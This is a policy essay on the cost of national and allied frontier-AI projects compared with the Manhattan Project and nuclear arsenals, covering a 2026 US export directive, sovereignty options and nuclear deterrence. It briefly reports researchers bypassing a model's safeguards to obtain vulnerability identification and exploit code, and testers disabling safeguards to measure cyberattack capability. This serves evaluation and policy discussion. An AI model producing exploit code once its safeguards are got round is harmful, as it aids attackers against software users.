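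A more basic objection is that the Manhattan Project was never close to the limit of what the United States could pay. The country was spending more than a third of its GDP on the war, and the project took 0.4% of GDP because that was what the plants cost. Roosevelt might well have paid three times as much if the plants had required it. The project shows that a frightened government will spend at least 0.4% of GDP, but it is weaker evidence of the most such a government would spend.

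Levin and Maas more cautiously treated the 0.4% as a rough size for a state's crash programme rather than a maximum. They estimated, very roughly, that such a programme would have ten to a hundred times the resources of the AI projects of 2020, none of which had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding. They also compared the sum with the F-35 fighter, which they expected to cost about $16 billion a year for sixty years, as evidence that governments will pay a lot for a much smaller military advantage.

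The history of government projects is a weak guide to private spending in either direction, since a company can keep investing for as long as customers or lenders supply the money. Investors' patience is probably the more immediate limit. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% in a day after its October results, partly because of worries about its search business. If shareholders or lenders refuse to cover such gaps, spending could stop growing well before a single run costs close to 1% of GDP.

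### What a fair comparison has to state

A complete comparison can still be short. For example: "In 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion worldwide on lasting assets, some of them unrelated to AI and nearly all of them privately funded. That equals about 2.4% of American GDP, six times the share that the Manhattan Project took in 1944." Readers can check or reject such a claim if it gives them:

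- the years that each figure covers, and whether it is a total or one year's spending
- the price index or GDP share behind the conversion, with its starting year
- what counts as AI: a run, a company or an industry
- whether hardware appears at its purchase price, its rental price or its amortised cost, and how long it lasts
- who pays, and whether they have spent the money or only promised it
- for foreign programmes, the exchange rate or measure of purchasing power

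## Whether middle powers should pay for their own frontier model

Middle powers, states other than the United States and China with real economic or military weight, mostly buy access to American frontier models. In June 2026 the American government interrupted that access for two and a half weeks. Within days, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that a group of allies could build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. That is slightly more per year than all nine nuclear-armed states together spend on their arsenals.

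### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

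Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order denied allies the model while attackers could still get the same capability elsewhere.

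The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

The practical damage was limited because most customers lost only Anthropic's newest model and could keep using the older ones, though Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the new model into their work and had to stop mid-task. The legal change was bigger. The US government had previously used export controls to restrict shipments of chips, and had briefly planned to restrict transfers of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite lawyers who consider this the first time the government had enforced export controls against the use of a running model.

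The first order made no exception for allies. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes allied leaders as unsettled as they arrived at that month's summit. One short episode is weak evidence of how often this will happen. But a June executive order created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, which gives the government a routine opportunity to intervene.

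### Leicht's $500 billion, item by item

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls himself a sceptic of such projects. He imagines a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join if their relations with Washington got worse. The coalition would set up something like a private AI company. Governments would pay most of the cost and own the result.

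| Item | $ billion over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Political compensation | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy: $10 billion for grids and power plants, $3 billion for running costs | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

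The items add up to about $500 billion, and some of them are supported by independent figures. Epoch AI's model of a data centre has a little over half a million chips per gigawatt, so 3 million chips would need about 5.6 gigawatts, within Leicht's range of 5–6. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $211 billion. Leicht's figure is 30–40% higher because he expects an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market to pay a premium. The $25 billion for interim compute would cover twenty months at the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX.

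The staff budget looks generous. It includes $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million a year each, because the project could not offer shares that might rise sharply in value. It also includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost less than $5 billion at the $5–8 million a year Leicht suggests. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving American companies.

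The energy budget, by contrast, is too small. Running 5.6 gigawatts of data centres for a full year would cost about $3.3 billion in electricity at American prices, more than Leicht budgets for all four years. Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial prices at roughly double American ones. But even a large error in the energy budget would barely change the total.

The $80 billion for political compensation is the item least like an ordinary project cost. It would pay for electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres and support for people who lose out from the project. Leicht says it is in effect "a package of bribes". He has no way to derive the amount, and some of the money would go on things that governments might have funded anyway. Without this compensation, the project would cost around $420 billion.

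### Where the estimate is weakest

The largest cost depends on a guess about how much compute the project would need. Leicht assumes it would need about as much as one leading American developer had scheduled when he wrote. The project would have fewer customers to serve than that developer, but perhaps more research to do. Leicht warns that his numbers "might be off by a lot".

The American companies have continued to expand since then. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 come to $69.8 billion, about one year of Leicht's budget for chips and data centres. A project of the size he describes could be well behind them by its fourth year.

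He also leaves no allowance for overruns. CBO adds 16% to the planned cost of American nuclear forces, whose builders have decades of experience. The same allowance here would add $80 billion, and a new multinational organisation could easily overrun by more.

The hardest problem, which money would not solve, is that the chips are American. Washington could refuse to export them, and it would have a motive, since the coalition would be trying to build the capability that the June directive restricted. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things that American companies need, above all the machines for printing advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. He hopes that Nvidia, which wants as many customers as possible, would then lobby for the sale. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up leverage that could otherwise help allies secure access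 to American models.

The project would also need American AI agents, which already write much of the code at leading developers. Without them, the coalition's researchers would work far more slowly. Leicht budgets $3 billion for access to them during the first eighteen months, but the companies that make them could refuse to sell. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

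Leicht thinks the project might release a frontier model about two years after launch if everything went well. In an interview on 19 June 2026, he said that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost (Reed, 2026). At that rate, the cost would be close to $600 billion by December. Leicht gives no calculation for the increase, which is about 44% a year when compounded. That is modest compared with the industry's training costs, which grow 3.5-fold a year.

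### The project and the arsenals

The following ratios divide Leicht's yearly average of $125 billion by ICAN's estimates of nuclear spending in 2025.

| Arsenal | $ billion a year | AI project as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 118.8 | 1.05 |
| United States | 69.2 | 1.8 |
| Britain and France together | 20.3 | 6 |
| Britain | 12.6 | 10 |
| France | 7.7 | 16 |

The close match with the world total is a coincidence that depends on the assumptions behind both figures. Changing only ICAN's assumption about Russia could add $15 billion to the nuclear figure, and leaving out political compensation would take $20 billion a year off the AI figure. The ratios for Britain and France are more informative, because no plausible correction would bring the project's cost down to that of either country's arsenal.

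But neither country would pay for the project alone. If the EU, Canada and Australia split the cost in proportion to GDP, they would spend about 0.5% of their combined GDP on it each year, a little more than the share of American GDP that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak. France would pay about $17 billion a year, more than twice its nuclear weapons budget. If Britain, Japan and South Korea also joined, France would pay about $12 billion a year and Britain about $14 billion, slightly more than Britain spends on its nuclear arsenal.

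Britain and France already have laboratories, shipyards and trained crews, so their yearly nuclear budgets pay for maintaining an existing force and replacing parts of it. The AI project would start almost from nothing, which makes the arsenals look cheaper by comparison.

Leicht's total also covers only four years, after which the project would still need new chips and staff. Epoch AI's model implies that 5.6 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $48 billion a year to run and replace. Including staff, but not the one-off payments to recruits, would bring that to roughly $61 billion a year. This is three times what Britain and France together spend on nuclear weapons. It would only maintain the project's capacity, and keeping up with the frontier would cost more.

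On the other hand, an AI company can earn money. Anthropic's revenue covered 96% of its operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, while OpenAI's covered 38% of its costs in 2025. At those rates, governments would pay between $2 billion and $38 billion of the $61 billion annual cost, although the project would need extra compute to serve so many customers. Leicht expects its first customers to be coalition governments and high-security businesses, and thinks it would need subsidies at first. He compares the arrangement to Airbus, the European aircraft maker that governments supported for years. Taxpayers would carry the early risk but own a company that, unlike a nuclear arsenal, they could later sell in part.

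### The rising price of entry

An older forecast shows how quickly the entry price has risen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated the cost of a final training run, and of the chip cluster needed for it, for successive generations of models, named after OpenAI's GPT series. The figures are in 2023 dollars, and those from GPT-5 onwards were predictions.

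| Generation | Training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | More than $1 trillion |

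Each range in the table spans a factor of ten, so the table is useful mainly for judging scale. The most expensive training run with a public estimate, at about $400 million, fits the GPT-5 row. A one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion fits the GPT-6 row. Leicht's $275–300 billion for compute fits the GPT-7 row, although he would spread the chips over several countries. On this forecast, a government that could have bought a GPT-4 cluster for less than $1 billion would need at least a hundred times as much for a GPT-7 cluster.

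Belfield concluded that allies should pool their money, as European countries did at CERN when particle accelerators became too expensive for any one of them. Sharing the cost would also spread the debt over several governments, so that none had to make one enormous bet. But he wanted the United States to lead the project, on the model of the F-35 fighter, for which allies pay into three tiers that determine their access to the aircraft and its technology. He acknowledged that the F-35 is also notorious for delays and overruns.

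A project without the United States was Belfield's second choice. The allies would have Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power in Canada, France and Scandinavia. However, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and he doubted that they could do without it. He thought the option was useful mainly as a threat to persuade Washington to let its allies in.

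*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, is more optimistic about building without the United States. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and then each run the model themselves, which would keep sensitive data at home. This division makes sense because a model costs the same to train however many countries use it.

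The essay is less convincing on cost. It argues that training is still affordable because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but that is roughly the price of the final run alone. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute as on final runs. The essay also cites DeepSeek as evidence that a country can reach the frontier with less money, but DeepSeek's widely quoted figure leaves out most of its costs.

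Its evidence on talent has a similar problem. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who grew up in France or Canada and now work in California. Those countries could try to recruit them, though Leicht's staff budget suggests how much it might cost to bring them back.

Europe's planned hardware is also small by frontier standards. The EU's five "gigafactories" are each due to have about 100,000 chips, or half a million in all. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Colossus 2, a single site belonging to Elon Musk's company, already has about 550,000. Leicht's project would need six times as many chips as all five gigafactories combined.

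### The case for paying

The argument for a sovereign frontier model resembles France's argument for its own bomb. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk American cities to defend Paris, so they wanted a deterrent that did not depend on his decision. A country that uses a foreign frontier model similarly depends on another government, which can withdraw access by letter. If economies and armies come to rely on the best models, a country without one will have to accept whatever terms the owner sets.

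Leicht thinks middle powers should pay for their own frontier model if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States cannot be a reliable supplier. A country that chooses a cheaper strategy is betting that one of these premises is false.

Allies have paid before to avoid this kind of dependence. The American military used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. But Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems at tens of billions of dollars, perhaps a tenth of Leicht's estimate. A navigation system also stays useful for many years without having to be better than everyone else's.

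Britain's deterrent complicates the nuclear analogy, because its submarines carry American Trident missiles. Britain needs American help to maintain the system in the long run, but the United States cannot take back missiles from a submarine at sea. Leicht's project would offer similar independence. The coalition could keep using the chips and models it already had, but it would need American permission again to replace the chips when they wore out, after about five years.

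Whether this is worth $500 billion depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much harm it would do. The project costs 0.5% of the coalition's GDP annually. If there is a 10% chance each year that Washington cuts the coalition off for a full year, a year without American frontier models would have to cost 5% of GDP for the project to pay for itself as insurance. That is slightly more than the EU economy shrank in 2009, during the financial crisis. The coalition probably doesn't depend on AI enough today to lose that much, particularly if older models remain available, as they did in June, but its dependence may grow. The calculation also assumes that the project succeeds, works from the first day and earns nothing.

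Leicht himself does not expect governments to pay. He told Reed that probably no treasury would happily buy a share, because the project has no clear business case and is vulnerable to American pressure. But he thinks the richest allies could afford it together, and points out that Germany has borrowed comparable sums through special debt packages.

### Cheaper forms of sovereignty

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments can get much of the protection they need without training a frontier model. They break sovereignty into parts and give a rough cost for each.

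| What a state would control | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Data centres that run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Its own data, with legal power to audit the systems that use it | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million each |
| Testing of models, and staff able to run and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

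A country could buy all of this for well under $1 billion, less than a tenth of what Britain spends on nuclear weapons in a year. The plan relies on open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Once a state has stored a copy, no foreign government can switch it off.

The price is low partly because the plan covers so little use. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is meant to run on at least 64 chips. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, 64 chips and their share of a data centre cost about $4.5 million, so $200 million would pay for about 44 such installations. That may be enough for ministries, hospitals and power companies during an emergency, but it would not replace American AI across a whole economy.

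Open models may also become harder to get. The US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models in July, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to download the weights and practise switching to them, instead of relying on a hosted service that could disappear as suddenly as Fable 5 did.

They would combine this with diplomacy. Allies could ask Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions, much as they negotiate security of supply in energy or defence. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay arguing for imports over national models, Leicht distinguishes three dangers that such deals might address: rising prices, rationing when compute is scarce, and a complete cut-off. Having several competing suppliers would protect a country against high prices, and data centres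 at home would help with rationing. Neither would fully protect it against a cut-off, so he recommends secure national facilities and a fallback model from a company in a close ally, such as Mistral in France.

Some economists would put even less weight on owning models. Luis Garicano argues that Europe should concentrate on adopting AI quickly and capturing the economic benefits. The Tony Blair Institute similarly expects states to fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI. On this view, the comparison with an arms race is misleading because a country benefits from a nuclear weapon without using it, while most of the value of AI comes from using it widely, whoever made it. A government that forced its companies to use a weaker national model could make the country poorer without making it more secure.

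### Building the capacity but not the model

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) look for a position between full independence and reliance on imports. They reject full independence as unaffordable, citing an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take a decade. But they think relying entirely on imports would leave Europe without a fallback.

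Their alternative is "AI latency". The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a latent nuclear power is a state that could build a bomb fairly quickly but chooses not to. Japan, with its large civilian nuclear industry and stock of separated plutonium, is the standard example. Europe would similarly prepare to produce a "good enough" model in an emergency without maintaining one at the frontier.

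Under the plan Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed in May 2026, a group of willing countries would begin with a permanent laboratory that adapts open-weight models, as a state-backed programme in Singapore already does. They would share data and compute, train specialists, and make government departments practise switching between suppliers. They would agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, such as a sudden export restriction. Washington imposed such a restriction the following month.

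They do not give a price. If the shared compute were the EU's five gigafactories, with half a million chips, it would cost close to $8 billion a year by Epoch AI's model, almost exactly what France spends on its arsenal. Since the EU already plans to build the gigafactories, latency might require little new money for chips. But governments would have to reserve the right to take the gigafactories over in a crisis.

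Speed is a bigger difficulty. The largest known training run would have taken about 400 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Half a million H100s could repeat it in 33 days. If the experiments beforehand used ten times as much compute as the run itself, the whole project would take about a year. Newer chips would be faster, but the June cut-off lasted less than three weeks. In a short crisis, Europe would have to rely on models it had already downloaded and tested.

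Latency also lasts longer for bombs than for AI. Japan's plutonium will remain usable for decades, and a bomb of an old design can still destroy a city. Chips become outdated within a few years, and engineers who never train large models soon fall behind on the leading developers' methods. Europe would have to keep spending to stay within a few months of having a useful model.

### Whether a trailing model is like a small arsenal

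Britain needs enough nuclear warheads that those surviving an attack could do unacceptable damage in return, which doesn't require matching Russia's far larger stock. If Russia built another thousand, Britain's deterrent would lose little of its value. A model that trails the frontier would be similarly good value if its usefulness also depended on passing a fixed threshold.

A model behind the frontier is good enough for many tasks. If it can process tax returns, translate documents or decide which software needs repair first, it does not get worse at these jobs when a rival releases a better model. Staying behind is also much cheaper than leading. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance for the same price improves 1.5-fold a year. Together,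 these trends would cut the cost of repeating a $400 million training run to about $95 million after a year. Even with ten times as much for experiments, the compute would cost around $1 billion, or about an eighth of the French nuclear budget. If a frontier run now costs $1 billion, the total would be closer to $2.5 billion.

However, a country defending itself with Kimi K3 against an attacker with a stronger model would be at a real disadvantage. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models in July 2026. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On a set of 41 real software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had switched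 off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a trailing capability as "a floor, not parity". They add that most successful attacks still exploit basic failures such as default passwords and unpatched software. A poorly defended country would therefore probably gain more, for now, from fixing these failures than from a better model.

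Leicht rejects the trailing model as an answer to American unreliability. He argues that if Washington locks the best models away, a follower will be too far behind to matter and unable to see what it is supposed to copy. If Washington keeps selling them, he argues, allies are better off buying. This leaves out temporary disruptions like the one in June, when the supply failed for two and a half weeks and then returned. A trailing model would have been adequate for that period. His argument is much stronger for a lasting cut-off, in which a follower could no longer learn from the leaders' models and the gap might widen every month.

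A trailing model would also not deter other governments as a small nuclear arsenal does. A country could not use it to punish a government for cutting off access, but it would lose less from a cutoff, which makes the threat of one less effective. Europe's closest equivalent to a deterrent is probably ASML, because withholding its machines would hurt the American AI industry directly. Doing so would hurt Europe too, but Europe would not have to spend $500 billion to acquire this deterrent.

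A coalition could also buy the cheaper protections now and decide on the full project later. By Leicht's figures, waiting a year would raise the price from $500 billion to $700 billion, so waiting costs less on average if the chance of needing the project is below about 70%. Counting the harm from a cut-off during that year, or the resale value of chips from an unneeded project, would lower this threshold. So would American developers becoming more secretive during the year, since Leicht expects the coalition to learn much of what it needs by hiring their staff.

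## Whether the United States should fund a national AI project

The United States already has most of what the middle powers would be trying to buy. The leading developers and the main designers of their chips are American, and investors are paying for the data centres. Yet an official commission and the Trump administration have called for a national AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project.

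### Who has asked, and for how much

The most explicit request came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build artificial general intelligence. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to authorise multiyear government contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide "associated funding". They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a DX rating, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

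The recommendation does not specify an amount. Reuters reported at the time that the Commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategies (Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Matching the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost $17 billion if adjusted for consumer prices, or $122 billion as a share of GDP. The commissioners could therefore have had in mind a programme smaller than NASA or one that cost nearly twice as much as the nuclear arsenal.

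The following February, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China. Later that month Chris Wright, the energy secretary, visited Oak Ridge, where the Army had built its uranium plants, to launch a joint session between more than 1,000 government scientists and staff from OpenAI. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). According to the laboratory's own account, *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, he called for a "Manhattan Project 2". The department also posted on X that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. These remarks were about urgency and victory rather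 than money.

President Trump's order of November 2025 made the comparison official. Published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), it calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The accompanying White House announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), named the Apollo programme as the inspiration instead. Scientific American pointed out that the order set no defined budget, but the order does state seven times that the work depends on money Congress has made available.

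The Genesis Mission also differs from the project the Commission wanted. Its purpose is to speed up scientific research rather than to be first to build artificial general intelligence. Trump told the energy secretary to report every year on the mission's scientific results, its partnerships and any further support it needs, but did not require the reports to include its cost.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the Department of Energy's proposed $1.2 billion office, and the temporary law that now funds the department expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it is "a decade-long endeavor" and cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. If Congress approved $1.2 billion a year for ten years, the total would be $12 billion, a third of the Manhattan Project's cost at today's consumer prices.

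### What public money would add

The simplest argument for a large national project is that the country has paid for one before. The United States spent 0.4% of its GDP on the atomic bomb in 1944, so it could presumably afford the same share now, when it is richer and not fighting a world war. The argument is right about what the economy can afford.

The argument for government funding was stronger for the bomb than it is for AI, because in 1942 no company would have built a uranium plant on its own. Today Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend, in a single year, about six times the share of GDP that went to the bomb. Berg and Ho noted in 2025 that the budget they assumed for an Apollo-sized national project was roughly what American companies would spend on Nvidia's AI hardware anyway if sales continued on trend.

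A national project would therefore have to contribute something besides money, and one possibility is to put the compute that companies already own under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimated that a complete project could bring forward the growth of training runs by about two years, and that pooling existing compute would account for about one of them. A government could do this without buying new chips, although the owners would want compensation and their customers would lose access.

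The government could also give AI projects priority in buying equipment. The Manhattan Project had a rating that put its orders ahead of other buyers', and the DX rating would do the same for AI. This would cost the Treasury little, but other buyers, such as a hospital or a power company that had ordered the same transformers, would have to wait. If equipment is scarcer than money, this part of the Commission's proposal might have more effect than the funding.

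Extra public money could be partly self-defeating. Adding $122 billion a year to the four companies' $720–740 billion would raise demand by about a sixth. If chip factories and builders could not expand in time, the government would mostly push up prices and take equipment that a private developer would otherwise have used. Berg and Ho acknowledge that their estimate leaves out price effects. The problem should ease over several years as suppliers grow, but a crash programme is meant to move faster than that.

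The case for federal funding is stronger for work that has no paying customer. Gil told Wilkinson that a huge effort is still needed to make existing scientific datasets usable by AI. A company that cleaned up decades of public data would share the benefit with every competitor, so it has little reason to pay for it. Much the same is true of training researchers. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the lessons worth learning from the 1940s concern talent and steady research funding, and that China has learned them better than the United States. Neither preparing datasets nor training researchers needs a budget anywhere near $122 billion.

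Private funding could also run out. If lenders lost patience and data-centre construction stopped, a government that considered frontier AI essential might have to fund it. But it could then buy or rent idle capacity at a discount, so this risk is more a reason to prepare a plan than to spend now.

### AI and the nuclear deterrent

A second argument is that AI may matter as much to national security as the bomb did, which would make its price a secondary concern. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes one way this could happen. The paper does not ask for a national project, but supporters of one could use its reasoning.

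Nuclear deterrence depends on nobody being confident of destroying all of an enemy's weapons at once. An attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, hit every silo before the missiles left, and shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale argues that these tasks are physically possible but far too expensive. He gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices, one side can always build more missiles than the other can afford to intercept.

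Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is engineering, testing and paperwork. A country well ahead in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while a rival without the same AI would still pay the old prices for its missiles.

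The argument is coherent, but it needs more than a tenfold saving. That would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In his example where missile defence becomes worthwhile, the interceptor costs $100,000, which is a hundredfold saving.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the industry's spending goes to intellectual work. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their costs. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay for production and launches, the other 31–51%. To reduce total costs to a tenth, they would also have to cut production and launch costs by about 70–80%.

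He replies that components would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He acknowledges that this is partly because manufacturers spread the cost of development and testing over very few units. An order for tens of thousands of interceptors would spread those costs much further, with or without AI. So AI might save less on mass-produced weapons than on equipment made in small numbers, such as star trackers.

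Rivals would also respond. Pimpale expects a country that saw itself falling behind to build more silos and submarines, sabotage the leader's training runs or supply chain, or seek a treaty that the leader would have little reason to sign. He also expects some of the damage to come early, because governments that merely believed their deterrent was weakening might put their missiles on higher alert. This is a problem for supporters of an American project because the United States already leads. A faster programme might frighten Russia and China into dangerous precautions years before it gave Washington any usable advantage.

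A lead also has to last long enough to matter. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Berg and Ho's national project would gain about two years, and the satellites and drones would take years to build after that. AI may speed up research so much that a small lead keeps growing, in which case two years could be decisive. Nobody has good evidence yet on whether this will happen, and the question matters far more to the security argument than how the cost of AI compares with that of the Manhattan Project.

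### Public control and the risk of a race

Supporters could also argue that a government project would be safer because elected officials would make decisions that company executives now make. Gibbons (2026) makes part of this case in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, with the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, individuals who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model comes later and less directly, when somebody misuses it, but she thinks the comparison is a helpful warning about giving one person so much responsibility.

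The nuclear comparison is less helpful as an argument for public ownership. Gibbons points out that members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and that some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision. Moving control of a frontier model from a chief executive to a president could leave just as much power with one person. The Manhattan Project is also a bad precedent for oversight. Officials told only a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, and the other members voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

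Critics of a national project worry more about racing. An essay published by Common Dreams calls it an illusion to think "safety lies in outpacing our rivals". It argues that scientists justified their work on the bomb by the need to beat Nazi Germany, that this threat had largely subsided before they finished, and that wartime secrecy suppressed those who objected. The version on ZNetwork adds that such secrecy damages public trust and democratic institutions.

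The history does not prove that an AI project would go the same way, and American companies are already racing one another without help from the state. How much a national project would add to that race depends on its design. Berg and Ho imagine the government consolidating private compute, which would leave fewer competitors at home. The Commission wanted Congress to fund the leading companies, which would keep them all competing, with more money. Both proposals have been called a Manhattan Project for AI, and either might encourage the Chinese government to respond with a larger programme of its own.

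The government can also control AI without owning it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models with a single order, at almost no public expense. The order was clumsy, but it shows that supporters of a state project need to explain what ownership would achieve that rules, inspections and licences could not. In a podcast, the nuclear policy scholar Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons (LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*).

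### Objections to the analogy itself

Some critics think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model whatever an AI programme would cost. Gibbons notes that writers have compared AI with electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. She thinks it is misdirecting policy.

One difference Gibbons emphasises is public release. The Army never offered the atomic bomb to customers, whereas AI companies offer their models to anyone who signs up, and people then find uses the developers did not foresee. A project that copied the Manhattan Project would have a plan for building the technology but none for what happens after its release. Gibbons also wants the American government to have the time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a programme organised around speed would probably give it less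 of both.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. The warning applies to budgets too. Half a bomb was useless, so it made sense for the Army to fund several ways of enriching uranium in the hope that one would work. AI can be useful at many levels of capability, so the government should justify each additional billion dollars by what it would add, rather than commit to doing "whatever it takes."

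The economic historian Adam Tooze objects on different grounds. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people reach for historical analogies in uncertain times because they find them comforting. The Manhattan Project is a story about brilliant scientists who helped to win a just war, so invoking it makes AI sound serious and suggests that things will turn out well. He thinks this hides how new the situation is.

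Tooze argued in the *Financial Times* on 2 October 2026 that what is new about AI is its political economy. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published an Arabic version, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). In his account, the bomb was a model of state-run industrial policy and began an era of government-funded research at large universities. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, at a time when research budgets were moving from the public sector to companies. Technology firms first paid for it with their own cash and have since raised money on Wall Street. The people in charge are now businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about existential risk, many listeners suspect them of wanting regulation that protects their market position. Tooze writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds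 and jerry-rigged financial engineering" are fuelling the technology.

AI may therefore be harder to stop. Tooze cites a post by Esteban Actis, who argued that halting the Manhattan Project in 1942 would not have noticeably affected the American economy, but that the economy would collapse if the AI boom stopped in 2026. Actis is right about the Manhattan Project, which was still small in 1942, when other war industries badly needed its workers and steel.

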